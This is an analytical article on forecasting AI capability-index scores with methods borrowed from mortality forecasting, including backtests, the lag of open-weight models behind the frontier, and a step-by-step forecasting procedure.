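Starting a forecast from observed death rates instead of fitted rates helps when the model fits the latest years badly. In *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, Belgium had the smallest average fitting error for recent years and was the only country where starting from fitted rates gave the best one-year forecast.

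For a capability index, the equivalent is to start from the last record-setting model instead of the trend line. The choice barely mattered on June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and the line stood at 162.0. For a broader test, at each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, a forecaster could fit a line to the reasoning models that had set records so far and predict the next record. That gives seven forecasts, made six weeks ahead on average. Their average error is 1.1 points when they start from the line and 1.3 when they start from the last model's score. A compromise that adjusts the line by the last two models' average distance from it also gives an average error of 1.1.

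The correction therefore adds little here. The latest value of the index is an estimate for a single model, with an interval about six points wide, whereas a national death rate is based on thousands of deaths.

Starting forecasts from observed benchmark scores is still only a proposal. It could help more on individual benchmarks, where the fitted score is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points. In September the record on the mathematics index was 170, according to Lee, while the record on the general index was 166. A forecaster who predicted mathematics scores from the general index would have started more than three months behind. However, part of such a gap may reflect the strengths of the company that holds the record, and the next record may go to a company with different strengths.

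### Giving recent data more weight

Clark gives more weight to mortality data from shortly before the forecast starts. AI trends change much faster than mortality trends, so a forecaster would need to halve the weight of data for every few months of its age. The table shows forecasts for June 9, 2026, when the actual value was 162.5. Each forecast extends a straight line fitted to every model, from GPT-4 onward, that had set a record by the time the forecast starts.

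| Last model in the record | Equal weights | Six-month half-life | Three-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 133.2 | 136.0 | 142.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | 149.2 | 163.9 | 173.1 |
| o3, April 2025 | 156.3 | 164.9 | 166.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 158.5 | 161.4 | 159.9 |

In December 2024, five of the seven records predated reasoning models, so weighting them equally made the forecast 13 points too low. A six-month half-life reduced the error to less than two points. A three-month half-life made the forecast 11 points too high, because it depended heavily on the rise from o1-mini to o1. That rise was equivalent to 23 points a year, a pace that didn't last. By October 2025 the recent pace was unusually slow, and the three-month half-life gave a lower forecast than the six-month one.

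No weighting could have made the forecast from June 2024 accurate, because the data contained no reasoning models. The six-month half-life looks good partly because it is easy to pick the best half-life once the results are known, and all four rows predict the same date.

Epoch AI has tested an extreme version of this correction by fitting a separate line to reasoning models, which gives earlier models no weight. That line predicted best on three of four measures. Of the six corrections, this one has the strongest support in AI data, but the right half-life is unknown.

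### Letting loadings change

If laboratories shift their effort from one skill to another, benchmark slopes estimated from older models will be wrong. Suppose a benchmark's score has risen by 0.10 logits per index point over its whole record, but by only 0.06 among recent models. If the frontier rises by 14 index points a year, a frontier score of 50% today would reach 94% in two years under the first slope and 84% under the second.

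The evidence that slopes change is indirect. WeirdML did not speed up when the other measures did, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted new models better from recent models than from old ones. Epoch AI's subject indices can't establish whether slopes change, because they are all built to rise at the general pace over the long run.

Chen and colleagues estimated changing loadings from 70 years of death rates at every age. Benchmarks rarely last long enough for this. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted fourteen months, which leaves few informative scores for estimating one slope, let alone several. A forecaster could reduce the noise by estimating one change in slope for a whole group of benchmarks, or by moving the slope only halfway to its recent value. In the example, the halfway slope is 0.08, which gives a forecast of 90%.

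Demographers can also assume that all ages will eventually improve at the same rate. Benchmarks have no natural common rate to converge to, because a benchmark's slope depends partly on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Letting loadings change over time remains a proposal for AI, and it could easily make forecasts worse.

### Forecasting developers together

Li and Lee modeled a group of countries with a common trend and let each country depart from it only temporarily. AI developers could also share a trend. The table shows a test of this on the seven developers in Epoch AI's data that improved on their best model in each of the two years from August 2024 to August 2026. The first method repeats each developer's gain over the first year. The second gives every developer the average gain, 14.7 points. The third also halves each developer's distance from the group average over the year,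 a rate chosen for illustration.

| Developer | August 2025 | Own gain | Shared gain | Shared gain, distances halved | Actual, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 171.0 | 164.7 | 160.8 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 164.5 | 160.5 | 158.7 | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 164.2 | 159.5 | 158.2 | 156.4 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 158.9 | 159.1 | 158.0 | 162.5 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 159.4 | 156.7 | 156.8 | 154.4 |
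| Mistral | 135.3 | 143.2 | 150.0 | 153.4 | 142.5 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 137.1 | 147.7 | 152.3 | 155.2 |
| **Average error** | | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | |

Forecasting each company separately would have put OpenAI 34 points ahead of Meta, but the actual gap was less than seven. Using a shared trend cut the average error by 40%, and letting the gaps between companies shrink reduced it slightly further.

The method failed for Mistral because the shared trend predicted a recovery that didn't happen, while Mistral's own past gain predicted its score almost exactly. Companies can also stop competing altogether, and the test leaves out those that did not improve in both years. It covers only one forecast date, so the result is encouraging but far from settled.

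### Following the path of the frontier

Making the speed of improvement depend on the level already reached works only for populations that follow others. In AI, the followers include open-weight models. The table shows how long after the frontier some of them reached the same score on Epoch AI's index, counting from the release of the first model with at least that score.

| Open-weight model | Score | First model at that level | Lag in days |
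|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 133 |

If the speed of progress depended only on a model's current level, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier would stay constant. The frontier took 323 days to go from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro. Applying that figure to DeepSeek-V3.2 would have given a useful but late forecast, with an open-weight model reaching Kimi K3's level in late October 2026, about three months after Kimi K3 launched.

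Small differences in score can change these lags a lot, because the frontier moves in steps. Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which gives lags from 217 down to 84 days. Measured against Epoch AI's smooth trend line, DeepSeek-V3.2 lags by 209 days and Kimi K3 by 156, so the improvement between them is about half as large as in the table.

The lag also depends on which date counts as the release. Epoch AI's data lists Kimi K3 as released on July 16, but Import AI (2026) reported on July 20 that British government evaluators were waiting for its weights. Counting from the release of the weights would make its lag longer.

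Epoch AI's latest general estimate, for January to May 2026, is that open-weight models lagged the record holder by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. For each day, the method takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the record holder was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher than the record holder, the lag rises to six months. The six-month figure fits the trend better, since gaining 8 points takes about seven months at 14 points a year.

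Epoch AI thinks even these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in an evaluation that included two benchmarks developers could not have trained on.

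The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 4 to 7 months for an earlier model in the same family, down from 6 to 10 months in its previous measurements.

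The newest figures, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), use a different index. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, almost four times its lag on Epoch AI's index.

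These lags can still support a rough forecast. Adding four to six months to the release date of Claude Fable 5 gives a forecast of October to December 2026 for the release of an open-weight model at the same level. Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level on Raschka's index when its weights came out on November 4.

Extending a trend in the lag itself is riskier. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) did this for one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, the day of Raschka's count. Doubleword warned that one benchmark didn't give a complete picture.

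The lag may change, because it depends on decisions by a few companies. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, but it offers Muse Spark only through an online service. If leading laboratories hold back their strongest models, the lag between public models shrinks even when the followers are no faster. If the frontier sped up to 28 points a year and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would also fall, to about three and a half months.

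This correction does not help forecast the frontier. No model has yet reached the next level, so a forecaster can only extrapolate from the frontier's own past scores.

### Setting intervals from past errors

Clark used test errors to set the width of mortality intervals at each horizon. Epoch AI already records errors up to 12 months ahead, but it used them to rank curves and not to set its published intervals. The last of those intervals, for January 1, 2027, runs from 166.2 to 176.4. That date is less than seven months after the last model in the fit.

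Using past errors instead would require more of them than the index can supply. If past and future errors come from the same distribution, and n past errors are independent, the next error falls between the smallest and largest of them with probability

(n − 1)/(n + 1)

A 90% interval of this kind needs 19 forecast errors. The published index covers about three and a half years. If the first year is used to fit the trend, the rest contains five separate six-month periods, enough for a 67% interval, and two separate one-year periods, enough for a 33% interval. Starting a forecast every week would give many more errors, but the forecast periods would overlap, so most of the errors would reflect the same shocks.

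Measuring nineteen separate ten-year forecast errors requires 190 years of data. Sweden's mortality record is that long, but the AI record is too short to provide even one. A forecaster can still calculate a ten-year interval with the random walk formula. For the record from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the formula gives a ten-year gain of 149 points, plus or minus 83 at the 95% level. This interval assumes that the average pace stays constant, but the pace changed in 2024.

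Short intervals also have to allow for revisions to scores. In September, Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, within about a point of the forecast from Epoch AI's trend line. By October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart, the model's score was 169, which makes that forecast about three points too low. Changes of method also cause revisions. Barry (2026) describes one in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

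### A procedure for forecasters

These results suggest a fairly simple way to make a capability forecast:

1. Save a dated copy of the index and the scores behind it. Record the software and reasoning setting for each score, and don't join results from different versions of a test. Decide in advance whether the forecast is for the frontier, one developer or open-weight models.

2. Start with a simple baseline. For the frontier, fit a straight line to record-setting models since the last clear change of pace, and compare it with a line through the longer record that uses a six-month half-life. For a developer behind the frontier, add the shared trend. For open-weight models, add a range of lags to dates the frontier has already reached.

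3. Backtest on an expanding window, refitting the index at each step with only the scores available at the time. Measure the average error and the bias at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Keep a correction only if it beats the baseline from several starting dates, including some before and some after a change of pace.

4. Publish the forecast with its index version, its horizon and the number of separate past errors behind the interval. Beyond the horizons in the backtest, give scenarios without probabilities. Over three years, for example, the frontier would gain 42 points at the present pace, 21 at half that pace and 84 at double. Set a date for checking the forecast, and score it against both the saved version of the index and the latest one.
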